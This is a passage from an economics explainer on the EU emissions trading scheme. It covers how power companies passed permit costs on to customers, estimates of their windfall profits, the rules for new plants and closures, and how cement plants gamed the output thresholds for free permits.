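Pass-through is hard to measure because fuel prices also changed while the permit market was new. Sijm and colleagues used prices traders agreed in 2005 for electricity to be delivered in 2006. They subtracted the cost of fuel and estimated how much the remainder changed with the cost of permits. For the Netherlands, pass-through was 78% in peak hours, when demand is high, and 80% in off-peak hours. For Germany, it was 117% in peak hours and 60% in off-peak hours.

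The method assumes that only fuel and permit prices moved the electricity price. It also assumed that coal plants set the German price, but gas plants set it in some peak hours, and gas became much more expensive in 2005. This probably made the 117% estimate too high. The results also depended on which months were included. With data from January to July only, the Dutch peak estimate was 38% instead of 78%. Sijm and colleagues summarised their findings as 60% to 100%. The abstract of the preprint, *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector*, had given 40% to 100%.

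They also compared hourly German electricity prices with prices in the same hours of 2004, before the scheme began, and adjusted for the price of coal. In January 2005, companies did not yet pass on the full cost of permits, but after that the afternoon electricity price closely followed the permit price. In September, Germans publicly debated whether companies should charge for permits they had received free, and the companies became more cautious for a while. Their managers then decided that passing on the full cost was the only appropriate policy and said so publicly, and traders went back to doing it.

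Fabra and Reguant (2014), in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, studied the Spanish market using companies' bids, which show the price asked for each plant and not just the resulting market price. The study found that companies passed on almost all of their emissions costs. Hintermann reports its main pass-through estimates, from the scheme's first 14 months, as about 110% in peak hours and 60% in off-peak hours.

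Fabra and Reguant attribute the high rate to how electricity companies compete. Auctions are frequent, and demand hardly responds to price. The permit price also raises costs for many competitors at once, so a company has little reason to cut its profit margin to keep customers. The off-peak rate may be low because owners accept low prices at night to keep their plants running until morning. Sijm and colleagues point out that restarting a plant is expensive, and that permits make it more so.

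One weakness of the earlier German estimates was that they assumed coal plants set the price. Hintermann studied a later period, 2010 to 2013, and worked out which coal, gas or oil plant would have been marginal in each hour, given demand, fuel and permit prices, and the output of wind, solar, nuclear and other plants that run regardless of price. Because he did not know exactly which plants were out of service, he simulated each hour 200 times with random outages and averaged the results. He then estimated how the actual electricity price responded to the marginal plant's permit cost.

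On average, each extra €1 of permit cost raised the electricity price by €0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from €0.81 to €1.11. The increase was about €0.72 late at night and €1.62 on working days between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. When Hintermann added controls for the year and month, the average barely changed, at about €0.94, but the interval widened to between roughly €0.48 and €1.40. He thinks these controls discard useful information, because his cost figures already reflect seasonal changes in demand.

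The three studies used different evidence (traded prices, bids and a reconstruction of the marginal plant), but all found that customers paid most of the permit cost. Zachmann and von Hirschhausen, in *First Evidence of Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through of EU Emissions Allowances*, found that rising permit prices affected German wholesale electricity prices more than falling ones did, so customers may also have waited longer for lower electricity prices when permits became cheaper.

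### What investors thought

Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2013), in *Profiting from Regulation*, examined daily returns on 552 European shares when the permit price halved in late April 2006. Shares fell in industries that emitted a lot of carbon or used a lot of electricity, especially those of firms that sold mainly within the EU. If permits had been mainly a burden, shares in companies with high emissions should have risen when permits became cheaper.

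In the working-paper version, Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2011) compared each share's return for 26 to 28 April with the return expected from its usual relationship to the whole stock market. German and French electricity futures, which are contracts for later delivery, fell by about 10% between 25 April and 3 May. Among power companies, share prices fell most at those with low emissions, such as Fortum, British Energy and Électricité de France (EDF), which relied heavily on nuclear or hydroelectric plants. Shares in coal-heavy companies such as Drax and RWE fell less. Shares in National Grid and Red Eléctrica, which run networks and do not sell electricity, hardly moved.

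The three-plant example produces the same pattern. If the permit price falls from €20 to €10, the electricity price falls from €48 to €44, and the nuclear plant loses €4 per MWh. A coal plant with free permits for 80% of its emissions also receives €4 less, but it saves €1.80 on the permits it must buy, so it loses only €2.20.

Share prices reflect what investors expected, not what companies later earned, and a three-day test cannot rule out the effects of other news about particular companies. The results for low-emission companies are also disputed. Bushnell and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Veith and colleagues, who used data from the whole trial period and found no significant link between permit prices and the share prices of clean electricity producers outside the scheme. But Veith and colleagues did find that the share prices of large producers in the scheme rose and fell with the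 permit price.

### How large were the windfalls?

Estimates of the total profit depend on the permit price, how much of it companies pass on to customers, and which gains are counted. Sijm and colleagues modelled the electricity markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands, assuming a permit price of €20 and free permits for 90% of emissions. With perfect competition and customers who did not react to prices, companies' profits rose by €13.6 billion a year, €5.9 billion from higher prices and €7.7 billion from free permits. When they instead assumed that large companies could use their market power and that customers would buy noticeably less as prices rose, the total gain was €4.8 billion, with a small loss from higher prices offset by the gain from free permits.

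In the model, companies with many nuclear plants, such as E.ON and EDF, gained most, even if they had to buy all their permits. Four others lost money in that case but gained if they got permits free. STEAG burned only coal, and Vattenfall Europe burned a lot of brown coal, which emits more than the coal that usually set the German price. The Dutch companies Essent and Nuon lost sales to foreign competitors with lower emissions.

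Sijm and colleagues estimated the windfall in the Netherlands alone at €300 million to €600 million in a typical year, about half the value of the power sector's free permits. Frontier Economics, a consultancy working for the Dutch energy regulator, had estimated only €19 million for the four largest companies in 2005. It assumed that the companies had sold 90% of that year's electricity in 2003 and 2004, when traders expected permits to be cheap, and had spent €50 million on missing permits in 2005. Selling ahead helps explain why first-year profits were lower, but it only delays the gain until companies sign new contracts. When the emissions figures came out in May 2006, the four companies had a small surplus of permits, so they had not faced the €50 million cost.

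In Spain, rising electricity prices more than covered the companies' costs. *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, the Carlos III University of Madrid's summary of a study by Fabra and Reguant, puts the windfall at 80% of the companies' emissions costs.

The largest figures come from Point Carbon's *EU ETS Phase II* (2008), a forecast for the second trading period, 2008 to 2012. WWF, an environmental campaign group, commissioned it from Point Carbon, a firm that analysed carbon markets. Point Carbon counted only plants that burn fuel and calculated

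windfall = extra revenue from higher electricity prices − cost of the permits that plants must buy

It used permit prices of €21 and €32, and chose a range of pass-through rates for each country after looking at prices in the trial period.

| Country | Free permits as a share of forecast emissions | Assumed pass-through | Forecast windfall, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 68% | 75–100% | €14–34 billion |
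| United Kingdom | 60% | 75–100% | €6–15 billion |
| Poland | 68% | 45–65% | €2–9 billion |
| Italy | 66% | 0–75% | €0–9 billion |
| Spain | 58% | 75–100% | €1–4 billion |

Germany's figure is high because its market is large and because coal plants set the electricity price about 75% of the time, which makes the price rise steeply with the cost of permits. In Britain, gas plants set the price 65% of the time. Spain gave its power companies fewer free permits, and low-emission plants, such as hydroelectric ones, set its price about a third of the time.

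These figures are forecasts, and the windfall in the formula is proportional to the permit price. After the recession reduced output, permits cost less than €21 from 2009 to 2012, so the actual windfalls were probably well below the upper figures. The forecast also leaves out the gains of nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which Sijm and colleagues included. WWF had an interest in a high estimate, but Point Carbon published its assumptions, and its pass-through rates for Germany are consistent with Hintermann's later measurements.

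### Why regulated prices weaken the effect

A company can charge for the opportunity cost of a permit only if it is free to set its price or sells at a market price. Where a regulator bases electricity prices on what a company has spent, a free permit doesn't raise the price because the company spent nothing on it. In the three-plant example, customers would then keep the €24. American policymakers counted on this when they gave utilities free sulphur permits.

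In 2008, the Polish and Italian governments still regulated the prices that final customers paid. A company that owned both power plants and a retail business might earn more from its plants but be unable to pass the higher wholesale price on to its customers. Even in Italy's wholesale market, Point Carbon found no clear link between permit prices and the gap between electricity and gas prices. It attributed this to the market's monopoly structure, which had kept prices high enough to cover the cost of permits anyway. It found a link in Poland, but a weaker one than in Spain.

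Regulated prices protect customers but reduce the scheme's effect, because customers whose bills do not change have no new reason to save electricity. A company that ignores the value of its permits may also run a coal plant when a gas plant would cost less overall. At €40 a permit, choosing coal saves €15 of fuel but uses €20 more in permits to cover an extra half tonne of emissions. The cap still limits total emissions, so someone else has to cut that half tonne at a higher cost than necessary.

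### The companies' defence

Power companies argued that they were pricing permits as they priced everything else. If a company bought coal cheaply last year and could resell it for more today, it bases its electricity price on today's coal price. On this view, charging customers for a free permit is no more improper than charging them today's price for coal bought cheaply, and it doesn't require any agreement between competitors.

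Point Carbon accepted this argument, even though it was writing for a campaign group. It attributed the windfalls to governments' decision to give permits away, not to improper conduct by the companies. It wrote that the scheme would largely have failed in the power sector if companies had not counted the permit price when deciding which plants to run. Higher electricity prices also reward companies that build plants with low emissions.

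The argument justifies the higher price, but not the free permits. In the three-plant example, customers pay €48 per MWh whether the owners buy their permits or get them free, so an auction would create the same incentive to save electricity and build cleaner plants. Free permits can even weaken the incentive to build cleaner plants. Point Carbon compared them to a capital grant for plants with high emissions.

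A second defence was that the estimates exaggerated what companies could keep. Sijm and colleagues acknowledged that their model left out investment. High electricity prices attract new plants, and in the long run the cost of building and running a new plant limits what existing ones can charge. Their figures therefore describe a transition period, before companies have had time to adjust. That period could be long, because power plants take years to build and last for decades.

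### How many free permits would have been enough?

Governments gave permits away partly to win the support of companies that feared losses. The number needed for that purpose is the number that leaves owners with the same profit as before the cap. In the three-plant example, a company with equal output from all three plants loses €2 if it has to buy permits worth €26. Free permits worth €2, about 8% of what it uses, would make up the whole loss. In general, if the order of the plants and their output do not change, the share is

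share = 1 − (rise in electricity price per MWh ÷ average permit cost per MWh)

For this company, the price rises by €8 and permits cost an average of €8.67 per MWh, which gives 8%. The permit price itself drops out, because doubling it doubles both figures. Pass-through and the mix of plants do matter:

| Company | 100% pass-through | 75% pass-through | 60% pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gas | 0% | 25% | 40% |
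| Equal output from nuclear, gas and coal | 8% | 31% | 45% |
| Only coal | 56% | 67% | 73% |

Raising pass-through from 60% to 100% cuts the share of permits the mixed company needs for free from 45% to 8%. At a permit price of €40, where coal becomes the marginal plant, the company would need no free permits, because the gas plant's €5 gain and the nuclear plant's €21 gain outweigh the coal plant's €15 loss.

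Point Carbon's figures allow a similar calculation for Germany. It expected fuel-burning plants to emit 338 million tonnes a year and to receive 230 million free permits. At €21 a permit, buying the remaining 108 million would cost €2.3 billion a year. The forecast windfall at full pass-through was €22 billion over five years, or €4.4 billion a year after paying for those permits, so higher electricity prices would have to bring in about €6.7 billion a year. Permits for all 338 million tonnes would cost €7.1 billion, about €0.4 billion more than that. The plants would therefore break even if they got roughly 6% of their permits free. At 75% pass-through they would need about 29%, and Germany planned to give them 68%.

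A British estimate from 2005 is in the same range. Sijm and colleagues report that IPA Energy Consulting put the British power sector's extra profit at £800 million a year, although the sector emitted 157 million tonnes and received free permits for only 134 million. According to IPA's model, the sector would have broken even with 45 million free permits, enough to cover 29% of its emissions. So a sector can make a windfall profit even if it is the largest buyer of permits in the scheme, as Britain's power sector was.

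Economists had reached this conclusion before the European scheme began. Bovenberg and Goulder (2001), in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, modeled the whole US economy as 13 industries. In many such models, owners can move their capital to another industry at no cost, so a carbon policy can never hurt the owners of one industry more than others. In their model, installing or removing equipment is costly, so coal mine owners can lose money when demand for coal falls.

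They found that the government could protect profits and share values in the fossil fuel industries by giving away only a small percentage of the permits. The cap forces the whole industry to sell less, which raises prices much as a cartel would, and the resulting scarcity rent far exceeds the profits that firms would otherwise lose. If the government gave away all the permits, firms would receive many times what they had lost. Protecting petroleum refiners and electric utilities as well would add little to the cost. The government could sell the remaining permits and use the money to reduce other taxes, so the policy could be both efficient and acceptable to industry.

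Bushnell and colleagues list several later simulations of the US economy, the American power sector and European industries under a carbon cap, in which free permits for less than 20% of emissions would have offset many industries' lost profits. In *Efficiency Costs of Meeting Industry-Distributional Constraints Under Environmental Permits and Taxes*, Bovenberg, Goulder and Gurney (2003) simulated sulphur dioxide permits. Their results suggested that the Clear Skies Initiative, the George W. Bush administration's plan to cut power-station pollution, would have given companies more free permits than they needed to preserve their profits.

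Market power can raise the share of permits that firms need free to keep their profits unchanged. In *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations* (2013), Cameron Hepburn, John Quah and Robert Ritz derived formulas for this allocation when a few firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Suppose three identical firms each produce at a cost of €20 a unit and emit one tonne per unit, and the market price in euros is 100 minus their total output. Each sells 20 units at €40 and earns €400. If a permit costs €4 and the firms have to buy all of them, each sells 19 units at €43 and earns €361. Each firm's profit falls by €39 and it spends €76 on permits, so it needs about half of them free. The share falls as the number of firms rises. With nine such firms it is about a fifth, and with n firms and a low permit price it is close to 2 ÷ (n + 1).

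An industry with three firms needs more compensation than one with nine because its firms pass on only 75% of the permit cost, compared with 90%, and earn a larger margin on each sale they lose. Bovenberg and Goulder assume that firms have no market power, so the two approaches are not directly comparable. If customers respond to prices differently, firms may pass on more of the cost and need fewer free permits.

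Free permits that protect a sector on average do not protect every company in it. If the government gave every power company in the three-plant example free permits for 8% of its emissions, a company with only coal plants would receive €1.44 per MWh and still lose more than €8.50 per MWh, while a company with only nuclear plants would gain €8 per MWh without needing any permits. To compensate the coal company fully, the government would have to give it free permits for 56% of its emissions, so the company with the highest emissions would receive the most help.

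## What do newcomers receive, and what happens when a plant closes?

A power station that opens after the baseline years has no past emissions, so grandfathering gives it no permits. Its owner has to buy permits, while competitors received theirs free. When an old plant closes, its owner may keep receiving permits even though the plant no longer emits anything. Congress accepted both results in the American sulphur programme, where new units generally got no free permits and closed units kept theirs. By contrast, all 25 countries that belonged to the EU when its emissions trading scheme began held back permits for newcomers in their plans for the first two trading periods, and most stopped giving permits to plants that shut. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* describes the treatment of newcomers as one of the most contentious issues in the European scheme.

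### Equal running costs, unequal cash

Suppose two identical gas plants, one old and one new, each produce 2.85 million MWh a year and emit 0.42 tonnes per MWh. At €18 a permit, each plant uses permits worth about €7.50 per MWh, or €21 million a year. The old plant's owner got these permits free but could sell them, so neither owner will sell power for less than the cost of fuel plus €7.50 per MWh, and the old plant cannot undercut the new one. The free permits also give the old plant's owner no cost advantage in building another plant, because it keeps them whether it builds or not and would have to buy permits for the additional plant like anyone else.

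But the old plant's owner has €21 million a year more to spend. An established company can use the money from its free permits to finance a new plant, while a newcomer has to borrow more, probably at a higher rate. This would not matter in a textbook market, where every profitable project finds a lender, but Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005) point out in *The Ten-Year Rule* that real lenders charge more to firms with large debts, little cash or unpredictable costs, such as the price of permits.

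This is a reason to help newcomers raise money, but it does not show that they need free permits for all their emissions. *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions* (Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato, 2006) also notes that existing utilities start most new projects, and suggests the name "new project allocation" instead of "new entrant allocation". Much of the help therefore went to companies that already had free permits.

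### What European governments offered

Each government set up a new entrant reserve, a stock of permits for plants that opened or expanded during the trading period. According to *EU Emission Trading*, a working paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, the reserves planned for 2008 to 2012 ranged from about 1% of a country's permits in Austria to about 45% in Latvia. Most governments granted permits in the order that plants applied, so the reserve could run out before later applicants received any. Germany promised to buy more permits on the market if that happened, and to pay for them out of the next period's reserve. Sweden was the main exception to free allocation because new power stations there had to buy all their permits unless they also supplied heat.

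A new plant has no emissions record, so governments usually set its permits by multiplying its expected output by a standard emission rate, often that of the best available technology. Companies had a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, since the European Commission barred governments from taking permits back within a trading period, a ban Germany challenged in court. Some governments avoided forecasts by assuming a standard number of running hours. Britain assumed 5,600 hours a year for power stations and Luxembourg 6,500. Germany's revised plan of February 2007 assumed 7,500 hours for gas and hard coal, and 8,250 for lignite, or brown coal.

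The emission rate mattered more. Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden used one rate for all fuels, while France, Germany and Poland gave new coal plants more permits than new gas plants of the same size.

Closure rules also varied. In Germany, a plant counted as closed once its emissions fell below 10% of its baseline average, and it got no permits from the following year. If its emissions fell below 60% of that average, the government cut its permits in proportion to the fall in the plant's use. Åhman and colleagues warn that a strict reading of this rule would also penalise a plant for switching from coal to biomass. Polish owners had to return all unused permits when a plant closed, while Italian owners could keep half of what remained for the year. Sweden and the Netherlands let owners keep their permits until the end of the trading period, but did not promise them any for the next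 one.

### How a closure rule keeps an old plant open

Åhman and colleagues compare four ways of producing the same amount of electricity, using simulated costs for American power stations and a permit price of €18. All figures are in euros per MWh. For new plants, the cost without permits includes construction.

| Plant | Cost without permits | Permits used | Full cost | Cost to the owner if free permits depend on the plant |
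|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing coal | 28 | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| Existing gas | 32 | 10 | 42 | 32 |
| New gas | 39 | 7 | 46 | 39 |
| New wind | 41 | 0 | 41 | 41 |

Suppose electricity sells for €45 per MWh, and the existing coal plant has free permits for all its emissions. If its owner can close the plant and keep the permits, selling them earns €20 for each MWh the plant no longer produces. Running the plant earns only €17, so the owner closes it. Under a closure rule, the owner gets nothing after closing, so the plant keeps running at any electricity price above €28. Society then pays €48 per MWh for electricity that a new wind farm could supply for €41.

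*New Entrant and Closure Provisions* (Ellerman 2006) shows with a general formula that the effect is stronger for a plant that runs less than it used to. Under the German rule, the coal plant could cut its output to 60% and still receive all its permits. It would use 60% of them and sell the rest, earning an extra €13 for each MWh it still produced. If its other costs per MWh did not change, it could stay open at an electricity price of €15, whereas without any carbon scheme it would have closed at €28.

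Neuhoff and colleagues simulated the British electricity system with a fixed permit price of €20. With no carbon price, owners retired only 0.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for economic reasons. When they had to buy all their permits, they retired 7.1 GW by 2015 and 14.2 GW by 2022. When they got free permits but would lose them if they closed a plant, they retired 2.5 GW by 2015 and 7.2 GW by 2022. Average emissions from 2005 to 2017 were 187 million tonnes a year with this closure rule and 178 million without it, a difference Neuhoff and colleagues did not consider large. Electricity was slightly cheaper with the rule because more plants stayed on the system.

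Actual closures fit the same pattern. In *Installation entries and exits in the EU ETS*, Verde, Graf and Jong (2019) studied plants that left the scheme between 2005 and 2013. Departures were concentrated in 2007 and 2012, the last years of the first two trading periods, as one would expect if owners waited to collect each period's final permits. To account for other causes of closure, they estimated each plant's chance of closing in a given year from data on the plant, its owner and the economy. They concluded that closure rules had most likely delayed departures, especially in the second period.

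### Germany's transfer rule

Germany softened its closure rule by letting an owner move a closed plant's permits to a new plant in Germany that made comparable products. Åhman and colleagues report that the new plant had to open within three months of the closure, or within two years in special cases. Ellerman gives the limit as 18 months before or after the closure. Austria, Italy and Poland had similar rules.

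A transfer is worth making only if the old plant's permits exceed what the new one would get from the reserve anyway. Suppose the owner of the coal plant in the table replaces it with a new gas plant of equal output. The coal plant's permits are worth €20 per MWh and the gas plant could get €7 from the reserve, so the owner gains €13 by transferring. With the transfer rule, the owner closes the coal plant once the electricity price falls below €41. Without it, the owner would wait until the price fell below €28, and with no closure rule at all, the owner would close the plant at €48. The transfer rule removes about two thirds of the distortion in this case. It would remove less if the reserve gave the new plant more.

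The German government also promised new plants free permits for up to 14 years, or up to 18 years if they replaced an old plant through a transfer. This promise made investment safer but committed future governments to free allocation long after the trading period ended. The Commission rejected the 14-year guarantee in Germany's plan for 2008 to 2012.

### What a reserve pays for

A newcomer's free permits look like help with its emissions, but Ellerman shows that they work as a subsidy for building. The government fixes the number in advance, and the plant keeps them however much it emits, unless it closes. Each extra tonne therefore costs the owner the full permit price, and the owner has the same reason to cut emissions as without the grant. What changes is the average electricity price that makes a new plant worth building:

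price needed = fuel + permits used + (yearly capital charge − value of free permits) ÷ hours run

Denmark offered new power stations 1,710 permits a year for each megawatt (MW) of capacity. At €20 each, these were worth €34,200. Ellerman assumes that a gas plant costs €600,000 per MW to build and that interest and depreciation come to 15% of that each year, or €90,000. The free permits would cover 38% of this charge. (Ellerman puts the charge at €75,000, which does not match the 15% rate, and concludes that the permits cover almost half.) If the plant runs for 5,000 hours a year, the permits lower the average electricity price it needs to break even by about €7 per MWh.

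Companies therefore build more capacity than customers need. The effect on emissions depends on what the new plants replace. A new gas plant reduces the demand for permits if it takes business from old coal plants. A new European factory that takes business from factories outside the EU increases that demand, because the foreign factories did not need EU permits.

### How fuel-specific rates favoured new coal

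Neuhoff and colleagues modelled a reserve that gave new gas plants 1,840 permits a year per MW and new coal plants 3,942. Both figures assume that a plant runs 60% of the time, so they come to 0.35 and 0.75 permits per MWh, roughly what efficient new plants of each type emit. With permits at €20, the cost of emissions after subtracting the free permits is:

| Rule | New gas, per MWh | New coal, per MWh | Extra cost of coal |
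|---|---|---|---|
| No free permits | €7 | €15 | €8 |
| 0.35 permits for either fuel | €0 | €8 | €8 |
| 0.35 for gas, 0.75 for coal | €0 | €0 | €0 |

Under the last rule, the carbon price no longer affects the choice between building a coal plant and a gas plant. The government gives a 1,000 MW coal plant permits worth €79 million a year, and a gas plant of the same size permits worth €37 million. Other power stations pass on the cost of their permits, which raises the price of electricity. If the price rises by €10 per MWh, the new coal plant earns €10 more per MWh than it would without the carbon scheme. Neuhoff, Åhman and colleagues (2006), in *Implications of announced phase II national allocation plans for the EU ETS*, found that some proposed subsidies for 2008 to 2012 were large enough to make new coal plants more profitable than they would have been without the scheme.

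Wind farms usually got no permits from the reserve because they have no emissions. In the earlier table, wind has the lowest full cost, at €41 per MWh. Free permits reduce the new gas plant's cost from €46 to €39, so a company choosing between the two would build the gas plant.

A subsidy for new coal plants does not always lead companies to build them. In the simulation of England and Wales by Neuhoff and colleagues, a fuel-specific reserve lowered emissions for 2008 to 2012 by 8.2 million tonnes, because companies built gas plants sooner and built no new coal plants. A reserve with one rate for all fuels had the same effect. But with more expensive gas and free permits that did not shrink over time, companies built coal plants, and emissions were 42.7 million tonnes above the base case, compared with 20.3 million tonnes above it when there was no carbon price. Part of this increase came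 from the higher gas price, since the base case and the case with no carbon price both assumed cheaper gas.

The simulation also kept the permit price fixed, which assumes Britain is too small to affect it. If many countries subsidise coal under one European cap, total emissions cannot rise, so permits become more expensive. Firms elsewhere then have to make costlier emissions cuts, and customers pay more for electricity.

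### Why governments wanted these rules

A government that lets a closing plant keep its permits rewards the owner for putting local people out of work. The owner might sell the permits to a factory in another country, and that country would gain the production and the tax revenue. A rule that withdraws permits on closure keeps the plant at home, and a generous reserve of permits for newcomers attracts new plants. Åhman and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government makes a sensible choice for its own country but all of them end up worse off. They recommended that the EU set the rules centrally and require every country to let closed plants keep their permits. The European Commission merely asked governments to simplify their second allocation plans and keep only the rules on newcomers and closures that were absolutely essential.

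Fairness was another reason, since few voters would understand why the owner of a demolished power station should receive valuable permits every year. In 2005, American officials still planned to hand out sulphur permits for decades using the 1985 to 1987 baseline. If that policy lasted long enough, the owners of closed plants could end up with all the free permits. This would not necessarily make emission cuts more expensive, since working plants could buy the permits, but it would give former polluters a permanent income from the public.

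Supporters of reserves also hoped to increase competition. A few large companies dominated many national electricity markets, and free permits could help an independent firm get a loan to enter one. A reserve could also offset the closure rule, which gave old plants a financial incentive to stay open and left new plants without free permits to compete with them.

A subsidy for new plants offsets a subsidy for keeping old ones open only if the amounts match. In the table of four plants, the closure rule gives the old coal plant an advantage of €20 per MWh, while the reserve gives the new gas plant €7 and the wind farm nothing, so coal remains the company's cheapest choice. If owners instead gained or lost permits worth €7 per MWh for every type of plant, the costs would be €34 for wind, €35 for existing gas, €39 for new gas and €41 for coal. The plants would then rank in the same order as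 they do by full cost. Åhman and colleagues therefore favoured a single rate for all fuels if governments insisted on adjusting permits, though they thought governments were unlikely to agree to it. Such a rate would still subsidise electricity as a whole, so companies would produce too much of it and customers would have less reason to save it.

### The ten-year rule

In *A Ten-Year Rule to guide the allocation of EU emission allowances* (2007), Åhman and colleagues proposed a compromise between permanent rights and closure rules. A plant's free permits in any year would depend on its activity about ten years earlier. Until 2011, existing plants would get permits based on their average activity for 2000 to 2002. In 2012, the base would move to 2001 to 2003, and so on. A plant that closed would keep receiving permits for ten years. A new plant would draw on the reserve for its first ten years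 and then join the same system as existing plants.

An owner who keeps a plant open under this rule still earns permits, but receives them ten years later. If the owner discounts future money at 10% a year, €1 in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 39 cents, today. The delay cuts the incentive to keep the plant open by about 60%. For the old coal plant, the €20 of permits per MWh would be worth less than €8 today, so its owner would close it once the electricity price fell below about €40. That is closer to the efficient €48 than to the €28 under an ordinary closure rule.

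The size of this improvement depends on the discount rate and on future permit prices. At a 5% discount rate, the delay weakens the incentive by only 39%, and the plant closes at about €36. If the owner expects the permit price to rise as fast as the discount rate, the delay does not weaken the incentive at all.

The ten-year rule also requires governments to ignore recent data for a decade. In May 2006 the Commission announced that it would use 2005 emissions to assess the plans for 2008 to 2012. Neuhoff and colleagues took this as evidence that policymakers cannot credibly promise to ignore information they have. Åhman and colleagues themselves suggested that moving gradually to auctions over ten years might be even better. If every firm buys its permits, a newcomer pays what its rivals pay, and an owner who closes a plant has no free permits to lose.

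### The reserve today

The EU now has a single New Entrants' Reserve in place of the national ones. It mainly serves industry, because most power companies have had to buy their permits since 2013. For the period that began in 2021, the European Commission filled it with permits left over from the previous period and 200 million from the Market Stability Reserve, which holds surplus permits off the market.

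The Commission also uses the New Entrants' Reserve to adjust free permits when plants open, close or change their output. According to the European Commission's *Bijlagen bij COM(2024)538* (2024), these adjustments had removed 116.8 million free permits for 2021 to 2025 by mid-2024, about 4% of the 2,791 million originally planned. A factory that produces much less can now lose free permits within the same trading period, a kind of adjustment the Commission opposed when the scheme began.

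## What do firms do when past use earns future permits?

An owner who loses permits by closing a plant has a reason to keep it running. Likewise, a firm whose permits depend on how much it emits or produces has a reason to emit or produce more, but it can't act on that reason if the baseline years have already passed. When Congress passed the American sulphur law in 1990, it used a baseline of 1985 to 1987, so utilities could no longer raise their baselines by burning more coal. Firms can change their baselines if they foresee which years will count, or if the government keeps updating the baseline. A firm that expected a cap on AI compute could similarly buy chips early to get more permits.

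### The effective price of a tonne

Suppose a firm that emits one more tonne today must use a permit worth p, but earns k free permits later. If permits will then cost p′, and the firm values €1 received then at δ euros today, the tonne really costs it

effective price = p − δ × k × p′

The firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost equals this effective price instead of p. If permits cost €60 now and later, k is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the effective price is €60 − (0.8 × 0.5 × €60) = €36.

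k can be well above one. If a firm's emissions in a single year determine its free permits for each of the next five years, an extra tonne in that year earns the firm five permits. The effective price can then be negative, and the firm gains by emitting more even if it has no use for what it produces.

How this affects the cost of the cap depends on the market. Firms A and B from the earlier example each emit 100 tonnes, share a cap of 120, and face a permit price of €60 when their free permits are fixed. Suppose instead that each tonne emitted this year earns half a permit in a second and final trading period, when permits again cost €60.

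| Rule | Permit price now | A cuts | B cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline fixed in the past | €60 | 60 | 20 | €2,400 |
| Updating for both firms | €84 | 60 | 20 | €2,400 |
| Updating for A only | €78 | 54 | 26 | €2,472 |
| Updating for both, price fixed by a world market | €60 | 36 | 12 | €2,784 |

When updating applies to both firms, both want to emit more, but the cap prevents it. The permit price rises by €24, which cancels the reward, so the cuts stay the same. If only A earns future permits, A cuts too little and B too much. In the last row, A and B belong to a large international market and cannot move its price. They cut 32 tonnes less than before and buy 32 permits from abroad for €1,920, although making those cuts themselves would have cost €1,536.

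Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, derived the best rules for such a two-period market. If the permit price is set outside the market, a firm's second-period permits should not depend on its first-period decisions. If the government must link them to past decisions, the best compromise generally uses both emissions and output. It follows the Ramsey rule from tax theory, which puts the heaviest taxes where they change behaviour least. In a closed market, the government can give permits in proportion to first-period emissions, plus an amount that no firm can influence, without raising the cost of the cap. But it should not link permits to output. Firms can meet a cap by producing more cleanly or by producing less, and rewarding output discourages them from producing less, so they have to spend more on producing cleanly.

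The result for closed markets holds only if every tonne earns the same reward. The EU scheme has not met that condition since 2013, because most power companies buy their permits while factories still get many of theirs free.

### European cement plants in 2012

For the trading period that began in 2013, the EU based a factory's free permits on its median annual output in either 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher. It adopted the detailed rules in 2011, after those years had ended. By then, demand for cement had collapsed in several countries, and plants stood to receive permits for cement they no longer made. The EU therefore added thresholds. A plant that produced less than 50% of its baseline output would get half its permits the following year. Below 25% it would get a quarter, and below 10% it would get none.

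*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a plant with a baseline of 1 million tonnes of clinker, the intermediate product that causes most of cement's emissions. Customers want only 400,000 tonnes. If the plant makes 500,000, half its baseline, it reaches the threshold and gets additional permits worth €2.9 million, at €8 each. The extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which costs €0.64 million in permits. The plant still gains overall if it loses €22 on each extra tonne of clinker before counting permits. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide earns about 4.5 permits and uses one, so the effective price of emitting it is roughly minus €28.

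Branger and colleagues studied 246 plants. They inferred each plant's output from its published emissions. They then used its earlier output, national cement consumption and other data to estimate what it would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds. In countries where consumption had fallen by more than 30% since 2007, many more plants than predicted operated just above the 25% and 50% thresholds. Based on the estimates, 50 plants in these countries would have lost permits, but only 20 did.

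Across the EU, the thresholds led firms to make an estimated 6.4 million tonnes of unneeded clinker, 5% of total output, with a 95% interval from 2.3 million to 10.2 million. In Spain, output was 28% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in Greece it was 56% higher. The extra production emitted 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The cap still limited Europe's total emissions, so these plants used permits that other firms could have used or saved.

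Companies reached the thresholds in several ways. One Portuguese company raised one plant's emissions from 34% to 64% of their historical level while cutting another's from 71% to 60%. Others exported clinker, mainly to Latin America and Africa. Some replaced cheaper materials in their cement, such as slag, with clinker, which made each tonne of cement more polluting. In Spain, clinker's share of cement rose from 76% to 82% in a year.

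| Rule for 2013 permits | Free permits for cement | Excess profit, compared with permits in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 million | €368 million |
| Thresholds, if firms had not reacted | 123.2 million | €207 million |
| Thresholds, as firms did react | 138.1 million | €278 million |
| Permits in proportion to output | 98.2 million | – |

Branger and colleagues report in the published version that the thresholds thus cut free allocation by only 4%, compared with 32% for a rule that tied allocation linearly to output. More thresholds might not have helped, because more plants would then have been just below one.

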